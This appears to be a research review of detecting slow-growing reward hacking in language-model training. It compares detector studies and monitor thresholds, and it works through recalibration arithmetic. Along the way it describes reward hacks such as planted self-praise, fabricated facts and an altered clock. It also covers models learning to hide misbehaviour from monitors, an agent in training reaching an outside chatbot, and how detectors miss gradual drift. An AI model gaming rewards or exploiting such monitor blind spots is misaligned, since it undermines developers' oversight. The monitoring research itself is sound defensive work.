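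No row in the table describes a threshold that was too high. Neither company reports raising a threshold after false positives, letting a baseline drift or requiring a signal to last longer before an alarm. But neither has published its detectors' settings or a history of changes to them, so this is only weak evidence that such changes didn't happen. A threshold that was too high could explain some of the flawed environments that Anthropic's review never flagged, but so could flaws that the review couldn't recognize at any setting.

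The closest documented case is Anthropic's decision not to use two kinds of classifier in its cybersecurity evaluations "due to their high flag rate". One kind blocks cyberattacks by users of its public models, and the other blocks dangerous actions when Claude Code, its coding agent, works on its own. Anthropic tested both on three of its four incidents and found that the cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three and the Claude Code classifier would have blocked two.

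That decision gave up protection to avoid unwanted alarms, but it was better justified than most such decisions. The instructions asked for a cyberattack, which was enough to trigger the cyberattack classifiers, so the evaluations could not have run with them on. Anthropic could have replaced them with a detector designed for the evaluations, and after the incidents it built one that looks for attempts to leave the test environment.

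## Which detectors have caught gradual reward hacking in experiments?

Few experiments have tested detectors on reward hacking that grows during a training run, and fewer establish when the hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the most useful test, an environment with a planted bias called CHERRL. Detectors that compared early outputs with late ones found the hacking in all six CHERRL runs that contained it, while monitors that judged each step alone missed it in three. But the researchers never tested the detectors on a run without hacking, so the false alarm rate of the successful ones is unknown.

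### Planting a known bias

CHERRL uses tasks that have no test suite, such as answering a medical question. A language-model judge scores each answer against a list of criteria, and a model can exploit the judge's biases to raise its score without improving the answer. To separate the two effects, the researchers used two judges. One scores the answer normally, which gives the clean reward. The other looks for a single feature that the researchers decided to favor, such as a sentence praising the answer. Training then uses the sum

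$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions), with four planted biases on each: particular words or phrases, a warm tone, self-praise and a rigid format. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, probably because those features were too rare there for the model to learn to exploit. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

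The researchers tracked two signals to date the onset. The first is the reward gap, which is the average difference between the biased and the clean reward. The bonus is 0.5, so a gap of 0.10 means that one output in five has the feature. The second is the shortcut's prevalence, which is the share of top-scoring outputs that contain it. Onset is the first step at which both signals, smoothed over five steps, pass preset thresholds.

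Any choice of levels is somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers tried 12 combinations, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and prevalences of 15% to 30%. They took the most common date as the reference onset and reported the range of dates as a reference interval. These levels place the onset much earlier in the hacking's growth than Deng and colleagues' SimHack criterion, which is met only when half of all rollouts hack.

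| Run | Reference onset | Lowest levels | Highest levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68 | 79 | 11 steps |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91 | 95 | 4 steps |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115 | 161 | 46 steps |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301 | 443 | 142 steps |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460 | 466 | 6 steps |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478 | 492 | 14 steps |

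The last column also shows how much a higher threshold delays the date. Moving from the lowest levels to the highest delayed it by 4 steps in the run with the sharpest change and by 142 steps in the run with the most gradual change. The earlier drift calculations predicted this pattern, and here it appears in real training data. However, an operator couldn't use this rule as an alarm, because it requires the clean reward and a description of the shortcut.

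### Fast and slow growth after onset

In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut surged by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. With the word bias on HealthBench, its prevalence went from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111, or about 2.2 percentage points per step. The format run on VerInstruct was the exception. Its prevalence took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, which is about 0.07 points per step. (The researchers smoothed this second curve but not the first, so the comparison is rough.)

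A share measured on 256 outputs has sampling noise of 2.5 to 3 percentage points. At that batch size, even the fast run would count as slow exploitation, and exploitation grew about 30 times more slowly in the format run.

The format was probably slow to spread because it was hard to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and each of the others in at least 95%. Varying the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0 hardly changed how fast the format spread. Developers may therefore have more time to notice a hack that is hard for a model to produce, but such a hack also produces a weaker signal at each step.

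The time of onset seems to depend on whether the shortcut starts out in good answers or bad ones. In the first 60 steps, the odds that a successful answer contained self-praise were a little over half the odds for an unsuccessful one. Early training therefore did little to reinforce self-praise, and both self-praise runs stayed below the onset levels for more than 450 steps. During that time, an operator watching for self-praise could have concluded that the alarm was too sensitive.

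### Finding the onset in the logs

The researchers then gave several detectors the logs of the six hacked runs, but not the clean reward or any description of the bias. The simplest detector was a monitor that read three examples, including the model's reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. A second version also saw the scores. Other detectors used Claude Code, a general coding agent, which could search the whole log and write scripts to analyze it. The researchers also built their own agent, RHDA (Reward Hacking Detection Agent), with tools for reading outputs, calculating statistics and keeping track of hypotheses.

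The table gives each detector's total distance from the six reference intervals. A date inside an interval counts as zero.

| Detector | Runs missed | Total distance | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 11 steps | $0.05 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 20 steps | Not reported |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 80 steps | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 0 | 86 steps | $1.54 |
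| Claude Code with Opus | 0 | 224 steps | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 0 | 329 steps | $0.46 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 3 | 172 steps over three runs | $0.003 |
| Step-by-step monitor with scores | 3 | 255 steps over three runs | $0.003 |

Both monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. In one run, the shortcut was to end with a phrase such as "feel free to ask", which is normal in a single medical answer. Late in the run, most top-scoring answers probably ended this way, so the monitors must have processed the phrase several times without flagging it. The evidence of the hack is that a rare phrase became nearly universal. The goblin mentions in OpenAI's models were similar, since one mention in an answer was harmless and only the trend was strange.

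Seeing the scores didn't help the monitor, presumably because a high score for one answer is unremarkable too. When the researchers repeated the test, the monitors' dates typically varied by more than 100 steps, compared with about 8 for the better version of RHDA, so the larger total distance in the table doesn't show that scores made the monitor worse.

Both monitors ran on Qwen3.5-plus, as did one version of RHDA and one of Claude Code, so a stronger underlying model can't explain the result. But the two agents processed at least 16 times as much text as the monitors. A monitor with a larger sample might have done better, although it still couldn't have detected a trend while evaluating each step in isolation.

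RHDA's successful searches began with steps spread across the run and then narrowed. In one trial on the HealthBench word run, it sampled early, middle and late steps, found the "feel free" ending, and counted how often that ending appeared at several points. It then checked the steps around the increase more closely and dated the onset to step 91, the same step as the reference onset.

Intermediate checkpoints were essential for dating the onset of hacking. In a development trial on the VerInstruct word run, an agent using a different model mostly compared the first checkpoint with the last. It correctly concluded that the trained model was hacking, but dated the onset to step 631, more than 500 steps too late. A developer who relied on that date to roll back the model would keep nearly all of the damage.

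The 11-step total also makes the slowest run, the format run, look easier to date than it was. RHDA dated the onset in that run to step 383, 82 steps after the reference onset, but the error counted as zero because the reference interval was so wide. In the other five runs, its dates were off by fewer than 8 steps on average.

The agents had the complete log, including late steps where the hack was obvious, and used those steps to work out what to look for in earlier ones. Nobody watching a live run at step 120 can compare its outputs with those from step 400, so these figures don't measure detection delay. The results show that the logs contain enough evidence to date the hacking, but an alarm in a live run could come much later.

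### False alarms remain untested

The researchers evaluated the detectors only on the six runs in which the model exploited the bias, leaving out the two clean runs in which it never did. A detector that raised an alarm on every run would also have caught all six. RHDA can finish without raising an alarm if none of its hypotheses holds up, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would raise a false alarm on a clean run.

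This gap matters especially for detectors that compare outputs over time. Training always changes a model's style, so a thorough search will find something that has become more common. The agent then has to decide whether the change is a shortcut or an improvement. Claude Code with Haiku dated the hack in the HealthBench self-praise run to step 158, about 300 steps early, because the answers were getting longer. With Opus, it dated the hack in the format run 180 steps early because it saw padding in the layout. Those changes may have been real, but in a live run the developers would have started investigating long before the planted hack rose sharply.

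*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has other limits. It tests one model with 4 billion parameters, and each run has a single planted bias that leaves visible traces in the text. RHDA's tools include checks for known shortcuts, and its developers tried it on at least one of the same runs while building it. The published detection dates average only the trials that raised an alarm, so "no runs missed" doesn't mean every trial succeeded.

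Even so, this is good evidence that comparison over time can reveal hacking that isn't apparent from a single output, though it is no evidence that such a detector would produce few enough false alarms for operators to leave its settings alone.

### Watching a hack become more likely

A separate experiment by EleutherAI tried to detect hacking while it was still too rare to observe. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model, called a donor, on coding problems paired with programs that exploit a flaw in the grader, with no reasoning in between. When the donor was then allowed to reason, it often worked toward an exploit. The researchers gave the first few words of that reasoning to the original model and let it continue.

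This produces far more exploits than the model would produce by itself, so the researchers have to correct for the help. They use importance sampling, which estimates the natural rate of exploits as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts, and $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The original model would write the opening words $y_i$ with probability $p(y_i)$, and the donor with probability $q(y_i)$. If the donor is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write an opening, an exploit that follows it counts as a thousandth of an exploit.

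The method estimated the actual rate poorly. At the first checkpoint, it gave a rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Most early estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000. Later, the method overestimated the rate, giving an impossible probability of 1.4 when the true rate was 35%.

The trend in the estimates was much more informative. EleutherAI used how fast the estimates rose over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually exceed a rate of 10%. Six of the 16 cases exceeded it, and all six had a steeper early trend than any of the other 10. When the opening words came from an ordinary language model told to encourage the exploit, the predictions were no better than chance.

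The perfect ranking is less impressive than it sounds because eight of the 10 negative cases came from models that had never been trained on exploits. The method mostly had to distinguish those models from one that had been. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning throughout, which gives a smoother learning curve than reinforcement learning. The donor needs examples of the exploit, so a developer would have to know roughly what kind of hack to expect.

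The estimates were low because the early exploits were often accidental. The model wrote a program that exploited the grader, but its reasoning showed no intent to do so. Among 56 early exploits, 62.5% had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" anywhere in the reasoning. Later, when exploits were common, only 17% lacked such words. A monitor that looks for intent in a model's reasoning may therefore detect little during the period when an early warning would be most useful.

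*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, did much to raise interest in reading a model's reasoning for signs of reward hacking. That paper and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* both found that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its misbehavior.

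### Stress-testing the evaluator

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, look for hacking by changing the model's output and scoring it again. Suppose a judge gives a high score to an answer full of bullet points. Software rewrites the bullets as paragraphs without changing what they say. If the score drops sharply, the judge was rewarding the layout. A second rewrite changes the content and leaves the layout alone. The method combines the two drops in score:

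$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}},$$

and flags the answer if $G$ is above 0.6.

Akter and colleagues combined this format test with two other detectors and tried them on 1,200 human-labeled cases from models trained against a fixed judge. They report a precision of 74% and a sensitivity of 79%, although other tables list 72% and 75% for the full combination. The format test alone caught 76% of hacks that relied on layout, but only 11% to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, which remain when the layout changes. A detector that tracked whether the judge still agreed with people caught about 70% of those.

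The paper also measures how reducing false positives affects detection. The method checks that each rewrite preserves the meaning, and normally 6.2% of honest answers trigger a false alarm. Stricter checks cut that to 3.1% but also cut sensitivity from 78.6% to 71.3%. Looser checks raised sensitivity to 82.1% and false positives to 14.8%. Halving the false alarms therefore meant missing about 7 more hacks in every 100. The paper doesn't report whether those extra missed hacks were slow or sudden.

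Its figures for raising the threshold are harder to trust. Sensitivity rises from 75.2% at a threshold of 0.5 to 78.6% at 0.6, then falls to 64.1% at 0.8. The fall is expected, but the rise isn't possible if the cases are the same, because a higher threshold can't catch more of them. The early-warning result is also inconsistent. Alarms reportedly came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality, with examples at checkpoints 3 and 4 of 10, but the stated procedure reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and raises no alarms during them.

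In a second part of the work, on games and simulated robots, 67% of the hacking emerged gradually. Akter and colleagues examined 50 hacks that their detectors missed. They attributed 11 to gradual drift, which the detectors missed because they compared short windows and looked for abrupt changes. Another 19 were too subtle to reach the threshold. The two groups probably overlap, since one case classed as subtle was a recommendation system that moved gradually toward clickbait. Its score reached 0.24, and the threshold was 0.30.

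They also tried a rolling threshold, set at the 90th percentile of scores over the last 50 checkpoints, and overall performance barely changed. But the language-model runs had only 10 checkpoints each, so the window would never have dropped any old data within a single run. The test therefore can't show how a rolling threshold performs once scores from normal behavior have dropped out of the window.

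*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version of the work, warns that results would be worse in real use, partly because of the burden of false positives and drift that would require continuous retraining. It doesn't measure either effect, but it estimates that raising the detectors' confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase precision from 78% to 85–90% and reduce sensitivity from 82% to 65–70%.

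### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have raised a detector's threshold in response to false alarms and then measured how much additional slow reward hacking the detector missed. Researchers normally choose a threshold once. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for example, sets each monitor's threshold to give a 2% false positive rate on honest episodes from before the reward-hacking training. One of its two benchmarks had only 187 such episodes, so about four of the highest-scoring ones effectively determined the threshold.

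Other studies cover only part of the question. Researchers can use METR's MALT dataset to measure how sensitivity changes with the threshold, but it contains finished transcripts and no training run. Hong varied both the threshold and the speed of the drift, but in already trained robots with faulty sensors.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports the closest experiment. One of its environments rewards a model for short biographies with many facts, and the model progressively learns to make facts up. Penalties from a language-model judge at the usual threshold did nothing to stop this. The penalties fully suppressed it when the researchers used a lower threshold and a more capable judge, among other changes. They found both of those changes critical. This is evidence that too high a threshold can let gradual hacking through. But the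 researchers set the thresholds before training, and the judge's verdicts changed the reward, so the result doesn't show the effect on detection alone.

In the biography runs, a probe caught 68% of the hacks in the data used to build it, but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking rose sharply, even though nobody had changed its threshold. The missing experiment on recalibration would therefore need to run an unadjusted copy of the detector alongside the adjusted one, to separate losses caused by the tuning from those that would have happened anyway.

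Researchers could use CHERRL's runs to measure how much tuning delays detection. They could tune a detector on clean runs until it raised few enough false alarms, then replay the hacked runs one step at a time to see how much later it responded than before tuning. CHERRL has only two clean runs so far, so they would first have to train more.

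## How can false alarms be reduced without losing slow changes?

Raising the threshold is the easiest way to reduce false alarms, but it does the most damage to the detection of slow changes. Other methods either reduce false alarms without making the detector less sensitive or add a second check to catch what a less sensitive alarm misses. No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on slow reward hacking in a full-scale training run, so support for each comes from calculations, evidence from other fields, or what developers chose to do after their own incidents.

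### Keep a frozen reference beside the rolling one

A rolling baseline keeps legitimate learning from setting off alarms, but it also adjusts to slow reward hacking and can miss it. A simple fix is to keep the rolling baseline for sudden changes, store a frozen copy of an early baseline, and compare the rolling mean with the frozen mean to catch slow changes.

This comparison is sensitive because averaging removes most of the noise. If each mean covers 100 steps with independent noise, the difference between them has an SD of 0.14, measured in units of the step-to-step SD, and a limit of three times that is 0.42. A drift of 0.01 per step, in the same units, takes the rolling mean past that limit after about 90 steps. If neighboring steps have a correlation of 0.5, the limit rises to about 0.73 and the drift takes about 120 steps to reach it. Under the same drift, a rolling rule alone would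 still raise an alarm only about once every 150 steps.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes the underlying problem in a family of statistical tests that rank each new observation among all the earlier ones. After a shift, the shifted observations join the pool, later ones look typical beside them, and the evidence fades. Ranking against a fixed reference set avoids this, but that method's median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations. The paper attributes much of the increase to how the method weighs evidence. It is designed to match the single best strategy for the whole sequence, which is a poor target when most of the sequence is normal. CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting to zero.

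The main objection to a frozen baseline is that honest learning can also move a signal away from it. A frozen baseline therefore suits signals that honest learning should not change, such as the share of rollouts that edit a test file. A deliberate change in the training tasks can still make the baseline obsolete, and someone then has to read a sample of rollouts before setting a new one. If operators reset it after every false alarm without reading any rollouts, it becomes a rolling baseline that updates slowly.

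### Run a cumulative detector beside the single-step one

An operator can run a CUSUM for slow drifts and a Shewhart chart for large jumps on the same signal, but the two must share the allowance for false alarms. If the operator allows one false alarm per million steps in total, each detector gets one per two million. The Shewhart chart's threshold then rises from 4.75 to 4.89 SD, and its average delay in detecting a jump of 6 SD rises from 1.12 to 1.15 steps. For a drift of 0.01 SD per step, a suitable cumulative detector takes about a step and a half longer.

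In theory, then, pairing has almost no downside. But because noise is correlated in practice, the operator should set the CUSUM's limit by replaying past clean runs, which takes a lot of data. At 232 steps per run, the SimHack average, an operator would need about 43 clean runs to expect a single false alarm from a detector that raises one every 10,000 steps. Someone also has to verify that those runs were clean, because if one contained an unnoticed slow hack, the operator would tune the detector to tolerate it.

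### Separate expected changes from harmful ones

A more ambitious approach is to build expected changes into the detector. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this with weighted conformal martingales, which treat detection as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

The software gives each new observation a score for how strange it looks and calculates $p$, the share of reference observations that look stranger still. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody can profit by betting on it. The detector bets anyway, starting with a wealth of 1:

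$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl[1 + \epsilon_i(p_i - 0.5)\bigr], \qquad \epsilon_i \in \{-1, 0, 1\}.$$

The detector chooses each $\epsilon_i$ from past values only, and setting $\epsilon_i = -1$ bets that the next observation will look strange. If every new observation had $p = 0.05$, this bet would grow the wealth by 45% each time and take it past 100 after 13 observations. The full method splits the wealth across several such strategies. When nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$, so a detector with its alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

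An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to harmless changes too. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, also showed that it can miss harmful ones. When the shift was present from the first observation, the martingale did not grow, because every observation looked like the rest. When the shift came soon after the start, only a small fraction of the simulated martingales detected it, even though it lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

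Prinster and colleagues account for harmless changes by reweighting the reference data. If one kind of input has become twice as common, its reference examples count twice as much. The detector then mostly tests whether the outcome for a given kind of input has changed. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the main detector starts adapting its weights and stops adding new observations to its reference set. The two can also help diagnose the cause of an alarm. If only the main detector raises one, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, but if both do, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to help.

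In a test on medical spending data, a harmless shift began after the 500th of 3,000 observations. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one did not. On images, the weighted version raised no alarm when up to 60% of the pictures had mild or moderate changes in brightness, but it did when 70% had severe changes. The next table gives the average delay, in observations, for detecting harmful shifts. The last column shows results for a method from Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks the model's errors directly, with a comparable limit on false alarms.

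| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Tracking errors directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The detector learned to ignore harmless shifts with almost no loss of speed. A training run could use the same idea when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a monitor flags more rollouts on hard problems than on easy ones, and the run moves on to harder problems. An ordinary detector would sound an alarm because flags increased, while a weighted detector would compare flags on hard problems with earlier flags on hard problems.

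Applying the method to training is still a large extrapolation. The shifts in these tests began at a definite point, and none of the delays above is for a slow drift, which the continual reweighting might partly absorb. The tests also used known outcomes, whereas a developer has only a monitor's verdict. Learning also changes what the model does with a given task, so the method would raise alarms for honest progress unless the developer applied it to a signal that only hacking changes. Prinster and colleagues corrected the theory after publication to add a missing assumption, which allows an observation to depend on earlier ones but not on their order. The correction did not affect the experiments, but order does matter in reinforcement learning, as the SimHack runs showed.

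### Count the flags that nobody has time to read

A monitor whose individual flags are nearly worthless can still reveal a trend in their total. If $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $b$ the share that hack, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false positive rate, the expected number of flags is

$$N\bigl[f + b(s-f)\bigr].$$

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 rollouts per step, with a 5% false positive rate and 85% sensitivity. When 0.1% of rollouts hack, it raises about 508 flags, of which fewer than nine are correct. When 1% hack, it raises about 580. The total varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 22, so the 72 extra flags are a rise of 3.3 standard deviations, which is large enough to notice in a single step. An operator who saw only that 98% of the flags were false might have muted the monitor and lost this signal.

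Hall and Thompson reached a similar conclusion after rerunning METR's tests with newer models. They judged AI auditors infeasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case, because of the false alarms, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is on average. Solving the formula above for $b$ gives such an estimate:

$$b = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}.$$

With 5.8% of rollouts flagged, the estimate is 1%.

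Smaller runs need more steps to detect the same rise in hacking. With 256 rollouts per step, that rise adds fewer than two flags to a baseline of about 13, an increase of roughly half a standard deviation. The operator would have to pool 39 steps to get the same evidence, or feed the flag count into a CUSUM.

Flags can also cluster, since several attempts at one confusing problem may all trigger the monitor. If each problem gets 16 attempts and the correlation between flags on the same problem is 0.2, the variance of the total is four times as large as it would be if flags were independent, and the 72 extra flags amount to only 1.6 SD. Counting flags separately for each type of task helps, as does measuring the variation in past runs instead of calculating it.

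The method fails if the false positive rate drifts. A rise from 5% to 5.7% would add the same 72 flags with no new hacking, and a fall to 4.3% would completely hide the increase in hacking. Such drift is a realistic danger because honest rollouts change as the model learns. In the penalized run where the model's internal representations drifted, a probe's false positives fell to nearly zero.

Reading a small random sample of the flags guards against much of this. Among 50 flags, a reader should find about seven hacks if the hacking rate has risen to 1%, and about one if only the false positive rate has changed. The chance of finding at least three hacks is 98% in the first case and 4% in the second. Reading 50 flags per check can therefore be enough to interpret hundreds of unread ones, provided the reader can recognize the hack.

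### Plant hacks that grow at different speeds

All these calculations depend on the detector's sensitivity, which a recalibration can change without anyone noticing. The developer can measure this directly by testing the detector on known hacks before and after each recalibration. The developer inserts the hacks into the material the detector reads and keeps them out of the model's training data.

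The developer should vary how blatant the planted hacks are and how quickly they spread, because testing only obvious hacks would not show how much a higher threshold weakens detection. The developer could raise the share of planted hacks to 1% in a single step in one test, over 50 steps in another and over 300 in a third, and record how long the alarm takes to fire each time.

Testing takes less computing power if the monitor scores a library of a thousand hacks once and the developer reuses the scores. Software can mix the stored scores into those from a real, clean run to simulate hacking that grows at any speed. The developer can then test a new threshold by replaying the scores, but has to score the library again after changing the monitor.

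OpenAI tried a simple version of this idea in July 2026, when it tested a new monitor for long coding sessions by replaying a small set of environments in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. By October, OpenAI listed tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get past the monitors) among its methods for evaluating monitors. Replaying a recorded incident shows whether a monitor would catch the same behavior again, but testers would need to vary the speed of a change to learn how it affects the detection delay.

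A developer can plant only hacks it knows about, so it has to look at real rollouts to find others. The library of planted hacks also becomes outdated as the model changes, and a team that tunes its detector to the library will get results that overstate how well the detector works. Reserving some kinds of hack for testing would help with the tuning problem.

### Reread what people dismissed

After a threshold is raised, the best place to look for missed hacks is among the rollouts that only the old threshold would have flagged. In the earlier example of a million rollouts with 1,000 hacks, reducing the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.5% lowers sensitivity from 85% to 53%, so the new threshold no longer flags about 320 hacks and 45,000 honest rollouts. Hacks make up 0.7% of that group, compared with 0.016% of the rollouts that neither threshold flags.

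A random sample of 300 rollouts from the group should contain about two hacks, with a 12% chance of containing none. Reading the sample would take 25 hours at five minutes per rollout. Even if the reader found no hacks, the true share could still be as high as 1%, or about 450 hacks. But if hacking became ten times as common, a new sample of 300 should contain about 20. Repeating the audit at regular intervals therefore works better for detecting growth than for counting missed hacks exactly.

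The same method applies to alarms that reviewers dismissed by hand. The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's verdict, since knowing that a colleague found nothing makes it easier to agree. The audit also corrects the records that operators use for later tuning. OpenAI also evaluates its monitors by auditing current internal traffic, which can find problems that don't appear in past incidents.

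An audit will miss most reward hacking that the detector scored as entirely innocent. In METR's dataset, the agent that altered the clock got a suspicion score of 0, so it would not have been in the group between the thresholds. Finding such cases takes a different detector or a lot of reading.

### Change what happens after an alarm

Even a good alarm is only useful if people respond to it well. Under OpenAI's August 2026 rule for its most serious alerts, a reviewer who is still unsure after 30 minutes is expected to pause the activity. OpenAI requires the monitoring behind these alerts for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, on models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to all use with tools.

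The company also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. That delay is short enough for most slow changes, if an alert goes out at all. But the rule covers likely violations of critical security boundaries, so most gradual reward hacking would not trigger it. The rule also gives staff a strong reason to want fewer of these alerts, and they could get fewer by raising the threshold. It would be safer to run a planted test after every threshold change to check that the alert still fires.

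A case from September shows the limits of relying on people. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an agent in training used a flaw in a network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to check it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after 2.5 hours, so most of the delay came after detection.

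In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a stricter arrangement. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, software now pages the security team and stops the job if monitoring finds that a model in research has reached the internet. A central control system can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. The automatic stop removes the temptation to dismiss this kind of alarm, but it also makes each false positive more disruptive.

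The same document has a provision that bears more directly on slow changes. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI reviews the alerts from internal use for changes in the underlying model's behavior. This review could reveal a trend across alerts that each looked minor, but it happens after training has already taught the model the behavior.

Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags, which should reduce the number of real flags that reviewers dismiss but will probably also make them uphold some false ones. Suppose that in the earlier example with 100 flags on environments, wrong dismissals fall from 15 to 5, while reviewers uphold 10 of the 35 false flags. Anthropic would keep 10 more flawed environments out of training but make 10 needless repairs. That tradeoff looks worthwhile given how the model it deliberately trained to hack behaved.

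Anthropic also expects to work more closely with environment owners to make its detectors more precise. Where this is possible, it may be the best remedy, because removing the cause of a false alarm need not lower sensitivity. A single badly written task could produce as large a share of a run's false alarms as the San Francisco patient with the weak electrical signal did in intensive care. The owner can repair that task, whereas raising the threshold for the whole run would lower sensitivity everywhere.

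The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have formal rules for changing alarms. The American standard ISA-18.2 covers the whole life cycle of an alarm. The plant records each alarm's purpose, setting, required response and the consequence of ignoring it, and reviews and authorizes changes to the setting. Operators can temporarily silence, or "shelve", a nuisance alarm, but the plant controls and records this, usually with a time limit after which the alarm returns. EEMUA 191, a British guide, adds benchmarks for workload, under which an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is manageable for one operator.

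Training teams could adopt most of this with little effort. An expiry date would keep a mute from staying in place after the reason for it is gone. A record of who changed a threshold, why, and the planted-test results before and after the change would have answered several of the open questions about the incidents of 2026. Such a record would fit into the structured safety documentation that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls on developers to complete before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

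But the analogy is imperfect, because nobody can derive the right limit for the share of suspicious rollouts the way engineers can often derive a fixed pressure limit from the strength of a vessel. A workload benchmark also measures only how many alarms people get, so a team could meet it by making the detector miss almost everything.

### A worked recalibration

Suppose a training run has 10,000 rollouts per step and normally produces 508 flags per step, with an SD of 22. The alarm threshold is 563 flags, which is 2.5 SD above normal. Over 2,000 steps in which nothing changes, there are about 12 false alarms, and the reviewers want fewer interruptions.

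The operator considers two changes, either of which would cut the false alarms to about two. The first is to raise the threshold to 3.05 SD, or 575 flags. The second is to raise it to 3.25 SD and add a CUSUM with an allowance of $k = 0.25$ and an average run length of 1,730 steps.

The operator then replays two planted changes. In the sudden one, hacking jumps from 0.1% to 1% of rollouts in one step. In the slow one, the signal climbs by 0.01 SD per step, so hacking takes about 330 steps to rise as much. The figures below assume independent Gaussian noise and a steady false positive rate. The counts of extra hacks are approximate and include hacks up to the average time of the alarm.

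| | Old threshold, 2.5 SD | Higher threshold, 3.05 SD | 3.25 SD plus CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 2,000 steps | 12 | 2.3 | At most 2.3 |
| Delay, sudden change | 1.3 steps | 1.7 steps | 1.9 steps |
| Extra hacks, sudden change | 115 | 150 | 170 |
| Delay, slow change | 53 steps | 97 steps | At most 57 steps |
| Extra hacks, slow change | 390 | 1,300 | 450 |

Raising the threshold alone delays detection of the sudden change by less than half a step and of the slow change by 44 steps, during which training rewards about 900 more hacks. The pair of detectors reduces false alarms by the same amount and delays detection of the slow change by at most four steps. It detects the sudden change a little later than the higher threshold alone does, so training rewards about 20 more hacks.

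The old setting would also be less useful in practice than it looks in the table. It raises a false alarm every 161 steps on average, so reviewers could easily mistake the alarm at step 53 for another false alarm and dismiss it.

If the noise is correlated, the operator would have to raise the CUSUM's limit until past clean runs no longer trigger alarms, then replay the slow change and record the new detection delay next to the earlier delay of 53 steps.
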